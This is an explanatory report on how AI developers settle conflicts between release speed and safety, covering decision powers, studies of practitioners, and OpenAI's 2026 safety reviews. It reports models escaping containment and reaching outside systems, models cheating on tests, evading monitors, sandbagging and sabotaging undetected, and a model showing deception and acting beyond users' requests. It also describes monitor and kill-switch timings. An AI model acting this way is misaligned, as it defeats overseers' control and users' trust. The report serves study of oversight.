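# How AI developers, users and regulators settle conflicts between speed and safety

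## Who decides when an AI system is released, and what each party stands to lose

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build general-purpose models, which are programs that learn from large collections of text, images and code and can answer questions, write software or carry out tasks on a computer. Releasing a model means letting people outside the company use it, in an app, through a connection that other businesses build into their products, or as a file anyone can download. The developer usually picks the release date. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, AI risk management remains largely voluntary, and there is no established way to check, before release, a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable.

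Releasing an AI system earlier brings in revenue and gives people a useful tool sooner, but it leaves less time to find faults, some of which would hurt people who had no part in the decision. Many developers have therefore published a safety framework, a set of rules for which tests and safeguards a powerful model needs before the company trains it further, uses it or releases it. Even with these rules, people can still disagree about particular models and release dates.

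### The parties and what they can see

| Party | Gains from speed | Risks | Can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | Revenue, investors' confidence, a lead over rivals | Lawsuits, the company's reputation, their own jobs | Whatever they ask for, mostly in summary |
| Product teams | Finished work in use, feedback, targets met | Blame, repairs, a withdrawn product | How the product behaves and what customers want |
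| Safety staff | Evidence from real use | The harm they work to prevent | Test results and incidents, within the access they have |
| Board | A more valuable company | Its legal duties, the company's survival | What executives and committees report to it |
| Users | Earlier access to a useful tool | Bad advice, leaked data, broken work | The product and the developer's publications |
| Affected people who are not users | Indirect benefits, such as better services | Fraud, fake images, attacks on systems they rely on | Often nothing until the harm arrives |
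| Regulators | A stronger domestic industry | Public harm, and blame for missing it or for blocking progress | Published documents and whatever the law lets them demand |
| Rival developers | A released product to study | Lost customers, stricter rules after someone else's accident | The product, and little of the testing behind it |

Executives face the most pressure from money their companies have already promised to spend. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a reading of the company's filing for a stock market listing, put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. In the same filing, Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," according to Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). The board answers for both the commitments and the risks. Anthropic is a public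 benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) raised the possibility that some investors would value its shares lower because of this.

Knowledge about AI systems is even more unevenly distributed than money. Developers know what data they used, which safety problems came up in development and how the model did on internal tests. They keep much of this private, partly for good reasons such as security and trade secrets. The leading companies also run internal systems more capable than any they sell. A few outsiders have begun to see more. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes how the company let four independent organisations examine its models and safeguards from inside.

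People who work inside the company may not have a clear view either. In 2026, models under test at OpenAI reached systems they were not meant to access. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) reports that engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. An executive deciding in June whether to release a model would have lacked that knowledge.

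People who never use the product have the weakest position. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of someone who uses an AI system to make intimate images of another person without consent. The victim suffers the psychological and social harm but has no contract with the developer and no subscription to cancel.

### From training to later updates

To build a model, staff collect and clean data, then start pre-training, in which the model learns general patterns over weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Executives approve the budget for this stage, and a board can refuse it. Safety staff can filter dangerous material out of the data and choose the tests to be run on the model. Users, regulators and rivals can do little at this stage because they may not know that training has begun.

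In post-training, the next stage, staff refine the model for particular uses, alternating between training and testing. They often use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Some developers put a formal decision point here. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. A model at the "High" level needs those safeguards before release. At the "Critical" level it also needs them during development, regardless of release plans. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.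 OpenAI called that standard an "aspirational north star", so it is not yet a requirement.

Next the developer's own employees start using the model, a stage known as internal deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats this stage as separate from both research and external deployment, with its own alignment tests (checks that the model behaves as its developers intend) and close monitoring. METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, made the case for caution at this stage in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). It argued that a capable model could sabotage research or escape the company's control while only staff were using it, or even during training. Tests run just before release would catch none of this, and the public would bear the risk without knowing about it or agreeing to it.

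Letting staff use a model before its release can also make the release safer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes giving limited internal access to a model built for long tasks. Employees ran into failures that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on those failures, added monitoring and restored limited access. This is the company's own account of a problem it caught, but it explains why safety staff may want some people to use a model early while opposing a wide release.

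Before a public release, the developer combines the model with an interface, filters and tools such as web search. Product teams have the most influence at this stage because they choose the features and the first customers. Executives give the final approval, and safety staff have a last chance to object. If the company keeps the model on its own servers, it can start with a small group of users and later restrict or withdraw access. Once it publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), nobody can recall them or stop the model from spreading.

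After release, users can respond to what they see by complaining or leaving, regulators by investigating, and rivals by adjusting their own plans. The developer watches for misuse and updates the product. Each update that changes how the model behaves again raises the question of whether to release it, on a smaller scale. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents among the sources for its risk assessments.

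METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the written safety policies of 12 AI developers. Nine policies included conditions for halting deployment, eight included conditions for halting development, and only six included both. Naver, Amazon and xAI had conditions for halting deployment but none for halting development, which is the stage that worries METR.

### Advice, veto and override

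Suppose a safety researcher finds, a week before launch, that a model fails one of its tests. If she can only tell the launch manager that the date should move, her role is advisory. She has a veto, the power to stop or delay a release, if the launch cannot go ahead until she withdraws her objection. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare such a veto to the procedure for a rocket launch, where controllers answer in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket.

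When she and the manager cannot agree, she may escalate the dispute by taking it to someone with more authority. If a higher authority then decides to launch despite her objection or the failed test, this is an override. In an informal resolution, conversation, rank or habit ends the dispute without a set rule, a named decider or a written record. For example, the two may settle it over lunch, or the manager may get his way because he is senior and the team has always deferred to him.

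A person's job title does not reliably show which of these powers they have. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues say people have control only if they can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or interrupt the action while doing so can still change the outcome. The advisory group would not meet that definition, because leadership can override it. By the same definition, they argue, different parties hold the powers to build, check and stop a system, and independent evaluators can examine it and give warnings but cannot halt anything.

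A veto can also do harm, because one person with a mistaken worry can hold back a product that would have helped many people. A company may therefore prefer advisers whose objections it must hear and answer. How much that arrangement protects the public depends on what the company's leaders lose when they go against the advice.

### Illustration: a two-week delay

In an example with invented figures, a company has a model ready to ship. Two more weeks of testing would cost the company $40 million and lower the chance of a $10 billion harm by one percentage point, say from 3% to 2%. The expected saving is 0.01 × $10 billion, or $100 million. Counting everyone's losses, the delay is worth $60 million more than it costs.

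The company, however, counts only the harm that it will pay for through lawsuits, fines and lost customers. If it bears 10% of the harm, the delay costs it $40 million and saves it an expected $10 million. Even a careful, well-informed company would therefore release the system without the delay, although the delay would be better for society.

Waiting pays for the company when s × Δp × H is at least C, where C is the cost of the delay, H is the size of the harm, Δp is the reduction in its probability, and s is the share of the harm that the company bears. With the figures above, the delay costs $40 million and reduces the expected harm by $100 million, so waiting pays only if the company bears at least 40% of the harm.

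| Share of harm the company bears | Expected saving to the company | Saving minus the $40 million cost | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 million | −$30 million | Ship |
| 25% | $25 million | −$15 million | Ship |
| 40% | $40 million | 0 | Indifferent, so willing to delay |
| 60% | $60 million | +$20 million | Delay |
| 100% | $100 million | +$60 million | Delay |

Economists have derived the same gap in more general settings. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models firms whose use of AI also exposes them to security breaches. In the model, a planner acting for society maximises W = π − e·p·L, where π is the firm's profit, p the probability of a breach, L the loss and e the weight of the losses that fall on outsiders. Whenever e is above zero, the level of deployment that is best for society is equal to or lower than the level the firm chooses.

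It is uncertain what share of the losses developers bear. Victims can sue under existing law, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that harms are hard to trace to a particular design choice and that responsibility is spread over developers, application builders, deployers and users. Developers also bear a smaller share of very large losses, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. For catastrophic risks, *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that firms collect the gains of development but leave the costs out of their release decisions. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) formally models one remedy, in which a developer must set money aside before deployment and gets it back only once the deployment has proved safe. A larger sum raises the developer's threshold for deploying.

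Companies sometimes choose to wait. Constellation Research, in *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety*, quoted OpenAI on a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models, during which it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The pause came after the incident with models under test, when another failure would have badly hurt OpenAI. Pausing then was equally consistent with OpenAI caring about outsiders and with its own share of the harm having just gone up.

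The illustration leaves out what users lose by waiting. If two weeks without the model cost them more than $60 million, society too should prefer to ship. When OpenAI held back training in 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* predicted longer waits for business developers and consumers. Harm can also continue during a delay. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a model of when to publish weights, adds the harm that builds up before release to the yearly loss from waiting, and tracks whether those defending against attacks have access to the model yet. However, part of the company's $40 million may be sales that a rival picks up, which is a smaller loss to society than to the company.

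The probabilities are also far less certain than the figure of one percentage point suggests. With these figures, delay is worthwhile for society if it lowers the risk by at least 0.4 points, while a company bearing 10% of the harm would need a reduction of at least 4 points. No current test can measure the risk of a rare disaster that precisely. Test results before release do not reliably predict behaviour in the real world, and models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A safety researcher who believes the delay lowers the risk by a full point and a product manager who believes the reduction is 0.2 points will therefore disagree about the release date even if both care equally about the public.

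They may also disagree about which harms belong in the $10 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI stopped assessing before release whether its models could persuade or manipulate people, relying instead on its terms of service and monitoring after release. In METR's comparison, Google DeepMind's framework covers harmful manipulation and NVIDIA's covers large-scale unlawful discrimination, while Meta's covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. The same model could therefore pass one company's tests on schedule but miss its release date at another.

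## What studies of AI practitioners show about speed and safety at work

Since about 2019, researchers have asked people who build and check AI systems what happens when concerns about a system conflict with its launch date. Most of this research covers responsible AI work inside companies, which includes work on fairness, safety, privacy and transparency. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 such studies.

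The review's search covered peer-reviewed papers published from 2018 to August 2025, and the earliest ones found date from 2019. Interviews were the most common method, used in 106 papers with an average of 27 participants. Surveys were used in 28 papers and workshops in 26, often alongside interviews. Only three papers used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches and questions people as they work, and two used controlled experiments. Most participants came from Western countries, and only nine papers included anyone from Asia. The review gives inconsistent figures for the United States: about 80% of papers in one passage and 38% in another.

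All nine authors had published studies that qualified for the review, and they started their search from 45 papers they already knew, so they were partly summarising their own work. Five of them work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft has a stake in how responsible the industry looks. But their main finding is unflattering to large technology companies, so it is hard to attribute to Microsoft's interest.

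### From volunteers to official roles

The early studies describe ethics jobs that hardly existed yet. For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people at established companies with large offices in California and drew on their own fieldwork in the industry. The interviewees, whom the paper calls "ethics owners", were responsible for ethics across many products, either because their employers had assigned them the task or because they had taken it on themselves. Nearly all said their roles existed mainly because of outside pressure, which had grown after scandals such as Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data. Many were still unsure where in the company the job belonged.

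For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations, mostly in late 2019, and found many of them through other interviewees' recommendations. Eleven volunteered for responsible AI work on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models headed for deployment. Some interviewees got managers' attention by asking what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem.

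In their review, Deng and colleagues describe a shift towards more formal practices from about 2023. In earlier papers, developers found bias by accident or started a fairness check after a casual chat at work. Later papers describe set procedures for fairness testing, specialised engineers and policy analysts, internal audits and, for some staff, performance targets that include good documentation. In one of the few studies to return to the same people, also covered by the review, Vaast interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. They saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as an important issue. Some of the apparent change may still come from recruitment, because researchers can now recruit people with official titles, who work at the companies most likely to have procedures.

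*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) describes such jobs, including those of four practitioners who worked at or with the same e-commerce platform. One managed the protocols for red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) and reported to leadership on its progress. Another ran safety tests before release and tracked the findings through tickets and quarterly reports. A third graded the severity of reported failures. Rakova's volunteers had to fit this kind of work around their other duties.

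Giving a serious finding a ticket and a severity grade still leaves open whether to delay a launch that is a week away. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), drawing on earlier research, notes that companies now formally assign many people to responsible AI, but that leaders still often push back when someone argues for it. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) compared four organisations and likewise found that their ethics structures were more visible than powerful.

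### How product schedules limit the work

More than 120 of the 161 papers in the review report that companies often rank responsible AI work below other AI development. These papers date from 2019 to 2025, so the new roles did not end the problem. Researchers keep hearing the complaint in different companies and years, but the count doesn't measure how often a company ships a product against its own staff's advice.

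In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) looked more closely at how this ranking comes about. They interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars. They called the ethics workers "ethics entrepreneurs" because these workers had no authority to require a change before launch and had to win support by persuasion. Product managers controlled the money and time, and leaders set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations. Product teams told one interviewee, Sam (a pseudonym), that they had no time and had to get to launch, though they were not hostile to her.

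Product teams often made this worse by asking for advice too late. Interviewees had good experiences when they joined a project at the design stage, when their suggestions could still change its direction. But many teams came to them only after training the model, shortly before deployment, when fixes had to be rushed or were no longer possible. A concern that would have been easy to address during design could then cause a missed launch. Some of the conflict between speed and safety comes from this habit, and a company could reduce it without lengthening the overall schedule.

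Performance measures also favoured launching products. One of Metcalf's interviewees said technology companies reward employees for revenue, launches and clicks. James, an intern in Ali's study, worked at a company that made its money from users' engagement. To slow the use of a feature, his team had to find evidence that leaving it alone would cost the company more money, and he never saw evidence that concrete. The company had already quantified the gain from engagement but not the harm, so it went ahead by default. James also had three bosses in three months. Frequent reorganisations like this particularly hurt ethics workers, because they depended on personal relationships that took time to build.

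The more recent papers in Deng's review describe the same limits on people in official roles, who often have to work within timelines and budgets set by product teams or model developers. Participants in studies by Lancaster and colleagues (2024) and Smith and colleagues (2025) said that unreasonable deadlines held back their work. Such deadlines often left time for only a surface-level check for bias. Managers put most new staff into product and model development. Responsible AI teams made up for the staff shortage by working beyond their formal roles, which many of the papers link to burnout.

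Start-ups find it harder to make time for safety work. Crockett and colleagues found in 2021 that people in small businesses knew they should test their models for bias but were busy keeping the business alive. Ethics owners had similarly told Metcalf and colleagues in 2019 that a young company could not yet spare the resources.

According to Deng and colleagues, regulation helps staff win support because it gives them a reason that managers already accept. Staff can present a fairness test as a condition for selling in a regulated market, citing the European Union's data protection law or its AI Act. The argument works best in companies with an established legal or compliance department. Even a law that has not yet taken effect can lead a company to create roles and set aside a budget. In the earlier example of a two-week delay, legal exposure raises the share of the harm that the company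 expects to pay for. However, staff may end up producing paperwork to satisfy the rule without changing the product.

Deadlines are only part of the explanation. More than 120 papers report that practitioners, including those assigned to responsible AI, lack the training to do it well. In one study, people tried to make a model fair by deleting the column that recorded a person's sex, although other columns can carry much of the same information. Over 100 papers found that guidelines and tools were too general to use on a particular product. More time would do little to help a team that does not know which test to run. A tight budget can also cause a lack of training, so these explanations overlap, and the studies do not separate them.

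### What people do with a concern

In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers an open question about whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on. They received 115 survey responses between May and August 2022 and interviewed 21 of the respondents. The engineers worked on all kinds of software, not only AI. The more a concern called the company's goals into question, the harder it was to resolve.

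| What the concern was about | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A bug | An error in simulations used for crane safety | The company investigated and traced it to a data entry mistake |
| A feature | Rounding map coordinates in a way that would deny some people insurance | The client rejected a fix, a manager threatened to fire the engineer, and he quit |
| A whole product | Telecoms software that an engineer suspected was used for surveillance | The engineer felt powerless because the product was already in use |
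| The company's business | Payday lending | The engineer saw no point in raising it, since it meant asking the founders to close |

The crane case went well because the company already wanted accurate simulations and recent accidents had made everyone nervous. Engineers with less welcome concerns often disguised them. A machine learning researcher worried that a project to identify people from their faces could lead to bias and surveillance. He steered it towards the easier task of checking whether two photographs show the same person by telling managers that the team was understaffed. Kate, in Ali's study, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. These tactics can change what a company releases, but the company's records will show a staffing problem or a quality improvement as the reason.

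Some engineers refused outright. One who worked on hospital software thought a rushed update would endanger patients, and told his manager to write him up or fire him because he would not do it. Management then reconsidered whether the update was necessary. Other engineers deliberately worked badly, moved to another project or left. One respondent who turned down a contract saw the company hire someone else, and wondered whether taking the job and doing it badly would have been more ethical.

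An engineer's ability to refuse also depended on circumstances unrelated to the seriousness of the harm, such as savings, dependants, or a visa tied to the job. A friendly boss could make it harder to object. In Ali's study, Dave left a company where he had started the AI ethics work, because he expected to have to tell teams to cancel a launch and saw no protection for himself if he did. At a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held at a machine learning conference, several groups asked for a veto that no other consideration could overrule. The attendees were highly self-selected, so the request is evidence of what advocates of responsible AI want, not of whether such a veto would work.

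A larger survey suggests that misgivings are common beyond the people who volunteer for ethics research. IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports that researchers in Oslo drew on a 2024 survey of 421 software developers, more than half of whom had felt regret about the social impact of a project at their current company. However, regret can come long after a release, and a developer who feels it may never have objected.

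### One decision about photographs

*Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026) follows individual concerns from the moment someone noticed them. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed 14 people who worked on AI systems against human trafficking, including researchers, technology developers and law enforcement officers. In their account, a concern has to pass through four stages. Someone must notice it, judge it important, have the means to act on it, and get the result built into the system so that it lasts.

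One interviewee, B, was a researcher helping to develop a tool that screens workers for signs of exploitation. Frontline practitioners favoured collecting photographs, which would help to tell apart workers with similar names. The developers weighed this benefit against the danger to the workers and concluded that there was "too much risk of harm", so the tool takes no photographs. It also restricts access to voice recordings and asks workers whether they want help to leave their situation.

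The concern survived all four stages partly because of where B worked. B credited the "luxury of time" at a research institute for its fieldwork and repeated revisions. The team also knew the limits of its own expertise and had met real users, who could quickly change its plans. When the project changed institutions, a partner organisation took over responsibility for the tool, so it stayed in use. However, the decision took away an easy way for staff to tell two workers apart.

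Another interviewee, D, reached a similar judgement but could not act on it. D was building a prototype to assess the risk of forced labour at sea and concluded that responsible development required long contact with the people who would use the tool or be affected by it. The fellowship that funded the work provided no resources, contacts or mandate for this, so D lost motivation and the prototype remained unfinished. H, who worked on business software for assessing supply chains, described a more familiar commercial limit: "we still need to drive revenue first". Ethics training might have helped an investigator in the same study who had nothing to add when asked about racial profiling, but it would not have helped D, who had already seen the problem.

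B's case rests on B's own account. Do-Ngoc and Carmel did not watch the system being developed, interview any workers or set out to test whether leaving out photographs kept anyone safer. The case also differs from a typical product launch because a research institute is under less pressure to sell. It is valuable because few accounts from commercial companies include all four of its details: a named option, people on both sides, a reason for the choice and a visible result in the product.

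### How far the evidence reaches

The people in these studies mostly chose to take part. Widder and colleagues say their results therefore cannot show how common any concern is. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. It is hard to tell which way this biases the findings, because people with a grievance have a reason to talk, but those in the worst position may be too afraid to. Ali and colleagues also told participants they were interested in barriers and challenges, which encourages stories of failure.

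Most interviewees had raised concerns or worked on them, and few had the final say. One exception in Ali's study was Siva, a director who had never consulted his company's fairness team. He said that the company was "well-managed" and that such issues rarely surfaced, although academics had criticised it several times for racial bias in its algorithms. One director cannot represent all the managers who have turned down a request for more time. Some may have had good grounds, such as a low likelihood of harm or a later update that would fix it. Deng and colleagues call for more research on executives, product managers and lawyers.

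Researchers can rarely check these accounts by watching the work. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), based on 22 interviews, reports that companies often red-team in confidential settings. The researchers based their questions on datasets and articles that the interviewees had already published, to make idealised accounts less likely. This makes the recollections more reliable, but it steers the conversation away from unpublished tests, including many that could delay a commercial release.

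Few of the studies deal with the companies that build the most powerful models. Most of the papers in Deng's review concern older systems that make predictions, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, and the authors ask for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. The earlier findings could overstate or understate how hard it is to put safety ahead of speed at these companies. They might overstate it because these developers have published safety frameworks with capability thresholds, which give safety staff a stronger basis for objecting than a general commitment to fairness does. They might understate it because these developers have far more money at stake in each release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that researchers know much less about how developers make decisions on internal deployment than on public releases.

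There is also little evidence on causes, because only two of the 161 papers report controlled experiments. Interviewees, who are well placed to know, blame deadlines for shallow testing. But nobody has compared enough similar teams with different deadlines to estimate how many more faults an extra week would uncover.

None of these studies measures how often an objection changes a release, which is the largest gap in this research. The nearest figure comes from a survey of algorithm auditors by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, which Ali and colleagues cite. 80% of the auditors said they had made recommendations that were never carried out, but this figure does not show what share of each auditor's recommendations was ignored.

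Interviews with frustrated staff can't show how often objections succeed. If staff at one company raised 100 objections in a year and 90 changed the product, while at another company only 10 of 100 did, a researcher who interviewed ten frustrated people at each would hear much the same stories. To tell the companies apart, the researcher would need a list of every objection and its outcome. Companies are unlikely to share such a list. Metcalf and colleagues observed that they rarely talk even about the products they chose not to launch.

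## How a model passes safety review, and how long testing takes

Companies seldom publish the objections their staff raise, but they sometimes announce delays. OpenAI announced several in 2026, and in November it described the checks its models now go through before release. The most important is the safety review, which a model must pass before it moves to the next stage. Most of what outsiders know about these reviews comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in looking careful, but its announcements are more credible when they report sacrifices the company made.

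### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's models move from research to employee use and then to public release. Both the model and its safeguards must pass a review before each move, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, which summarises the November account. The table below combines that summary with the description of monitoring in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

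| Stage | What the model can reach | Evidence gathered for the next decision | If something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computers, with no live internet access | Tests of whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions | If a model reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work |
| Use by employees | The internet and company systems | Further safety tests, alerts from employees' use, tests by outside parties | Monitors automatically stop activity that may be unauthorised |
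| Public release | Customers' files, accounts and tools | Alerts and incidents from real use | The monitor pauses the task for the user to check, or stops it |

OpenAI added the check before employees' use fairly recently, while preparing GPT-6 Astra, which it launched in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls this check a "blocking" evaluation, meaning that employees cannot start using a model until it passes.

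A review can also pass a model with conditions. OpenAI released Astra to the public but at first gave its most advanced cybersecurity functions only to a small group of testers. A model that fails stays at its current stage while staff retrain it or strengthen its safeguards, and sometimes the company abandons it. The company's leadership can overrule the internal group that advises on safeguards.

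If a model misbehaves between reviews, staff need a way to stop it. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every job in which a research model produces output. The system halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if Control Room breaks down, so a fault cannot leave a model running unsupervised.

The 35 seconds begin only when someone decides to stop the job. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and must otherwise pause the work. A model could therefore run for about an hour after the first detection even if everyone met their targets. The automatic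 pause removes this wait only when a model reaches the internet.

### The written argument behind a review

To judge whether a model is safe enough, a reviewer needs both test results and an explanation of why the tests and safeguards together cover the ways the model could cause harm. A safety case sets out that explanation in writing. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties the safety case to a particular context. For example, an argument that relies on a model having no internet access does not apply once employees connect the model to their email.

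On 20 September 2026, a research model at OpenAI gained limited internet access during training. According to the company's report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, but monitoring did detect the access. It raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received the alert three minutes later, according to Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI Again Pauses Frontier Model Training* (2026). Because the safety case stated both assumptions, OpenAI could see which one had failed and what had limited the damage.

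The same incident shows the weakness of safety cases. Before 20 September, a reviewer could have found the argument logical and approved a training run whose main barrier had a gap. Reviewers therefore need evidence from people or models that have tried to disprove the assumptions. OpenAI now has teams of its own models try to escape from the research environment or reach the internet.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that companies set up processes for reviewing safety cases as well as producing them. Otherwise, the only people who examine the argument for going ahead with a model may be those who want to go ahead.

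OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases in training eight days after the incident. They cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and the investigation of incidents in which a model does something its developers did not intend. OpenAI conceded that it would be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because AI models become complex in new ways at each level of capability. The company had already called the document supporting the September training run a "safety case", but it probably fell short of the standard an aircraft maker would have to meet.

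### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind differ

Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind tests models for capability thresholds it calls "critical capability levels". When a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before launching the model publicly. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it extended this review to large-scale internal deployment.

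Anthropic relies more on regular reporting. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, once committed it to pausing training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* recounts that Anthropic withdrew that commitment in February 2026, arguing that one developer pausing alone could leave the world less safe. The revised policy calls for Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months.

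These triggers can fail in different ways. If tests underestimate a model's capabilities, its results may never reach the threshold that starts a Google DeepMind review. At Anthropic, a risk may emerge between two reports. OpenAI reviews a model at every move, which avoids both problems, but reviewers under pressure to keep models moving may start to treat the reviews as routine.

Written commitments are also an imperfect guide to what companies do. Beijing Business Today reported that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and suspended non-essential training after models that outside partners were testing reached real companies' systems. Anthropic did this months after dropping its commitment to pause.

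### Astra from August to October 2026

OpenAI's delays began with an incident in July, when models under test reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI learned of it a week later. OpenAI then halted research jobs in which its most capable models could run code or use tools with internet access, and restarted each job once it met new controls.

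OpenAI later tested the safeguards its public products had at the time of the incident and concluded that they would have prevented it. The company had therefore protected its customers' use of its models better than its own research. Its monitoring had covered internal coding agents and the largest reinforcement learning runs, but not every training or test run in which a model used tools. METR had warned about this gap in protection before release in 2025.

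Astra had no part in the July incident, but on 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. OpenAI had reached its conclusion about Astra the night before, after a few days of tests and expert assessments. It paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and Axios reported that it would slow the model's development and release.

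The phrase "cannot rule out" reverses the burden of proof that James, the intern in Ali and colleagues' study, faced. At OpenAI in August, uncertainty about Astra was enough to stop some work on it.

On 18 August OpenAI announced its two-week pause in reinforcement learning. Its largest planned run remained on hold while staff trained smaller models and looked for more evidence that they behaved as intended. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* noted that OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the new, more secure environments first. That order made sense because stopping safety research too would have delayed the evidence needed to end the pause. The large run restarted on 28 August.

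Four days later OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. It might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Outside the benchmarks, experts watched it find and exploit new flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system.

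The same announcement declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release, and the model went on sale on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. Two results show what OpenAI accepted as evidence:

- In tests with prompts written to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past the model's own refusals, so the decision also relied on filters, monitoring and limits on access.
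- OpenAI gave both models very hard or impossible tasks and left bait in the surrounding systems, to see whether they would cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol went for the bait in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

Astra was also harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, which counted against releasing it. It had more control over the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and was less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI replied that these results came mostly from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke fewer safety restrictions overall. Both points are reasonable, but monitoring was one of the safeguards that justified the release, and Astra was the model that most needed it.

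The September incident led to a pause that OpenAI's November account dates from 20 September to 1 October. According to a statement quoted by IANS, the company stopped the affected training run, then decided to pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch had also failed. OpenAI built Control Room to keep working when other systems fail, presumably because a kill switch is most useful when other things are already going wrong.

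During this pause OpenAI also held back a finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra, an update it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported on 28 September that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception. It also went beyond what users had asked for without checking with them.

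This is the clearest case of an OpenAI review stopping a release, because the company had a launch month, a named model and a stated reason. It is still weaker evidence than it looks. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, so withholding an update was a smaller sacrifice for OpenAI than withholding its only advanced model would have been. The company confirmed the decision only after the Wall Street Journal reported it. Outsiders also cannot tell how far the model fell short of the standard, or whether GPT-6 Astra would have met the same standard a month earlier.

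### What the delays cost and changed

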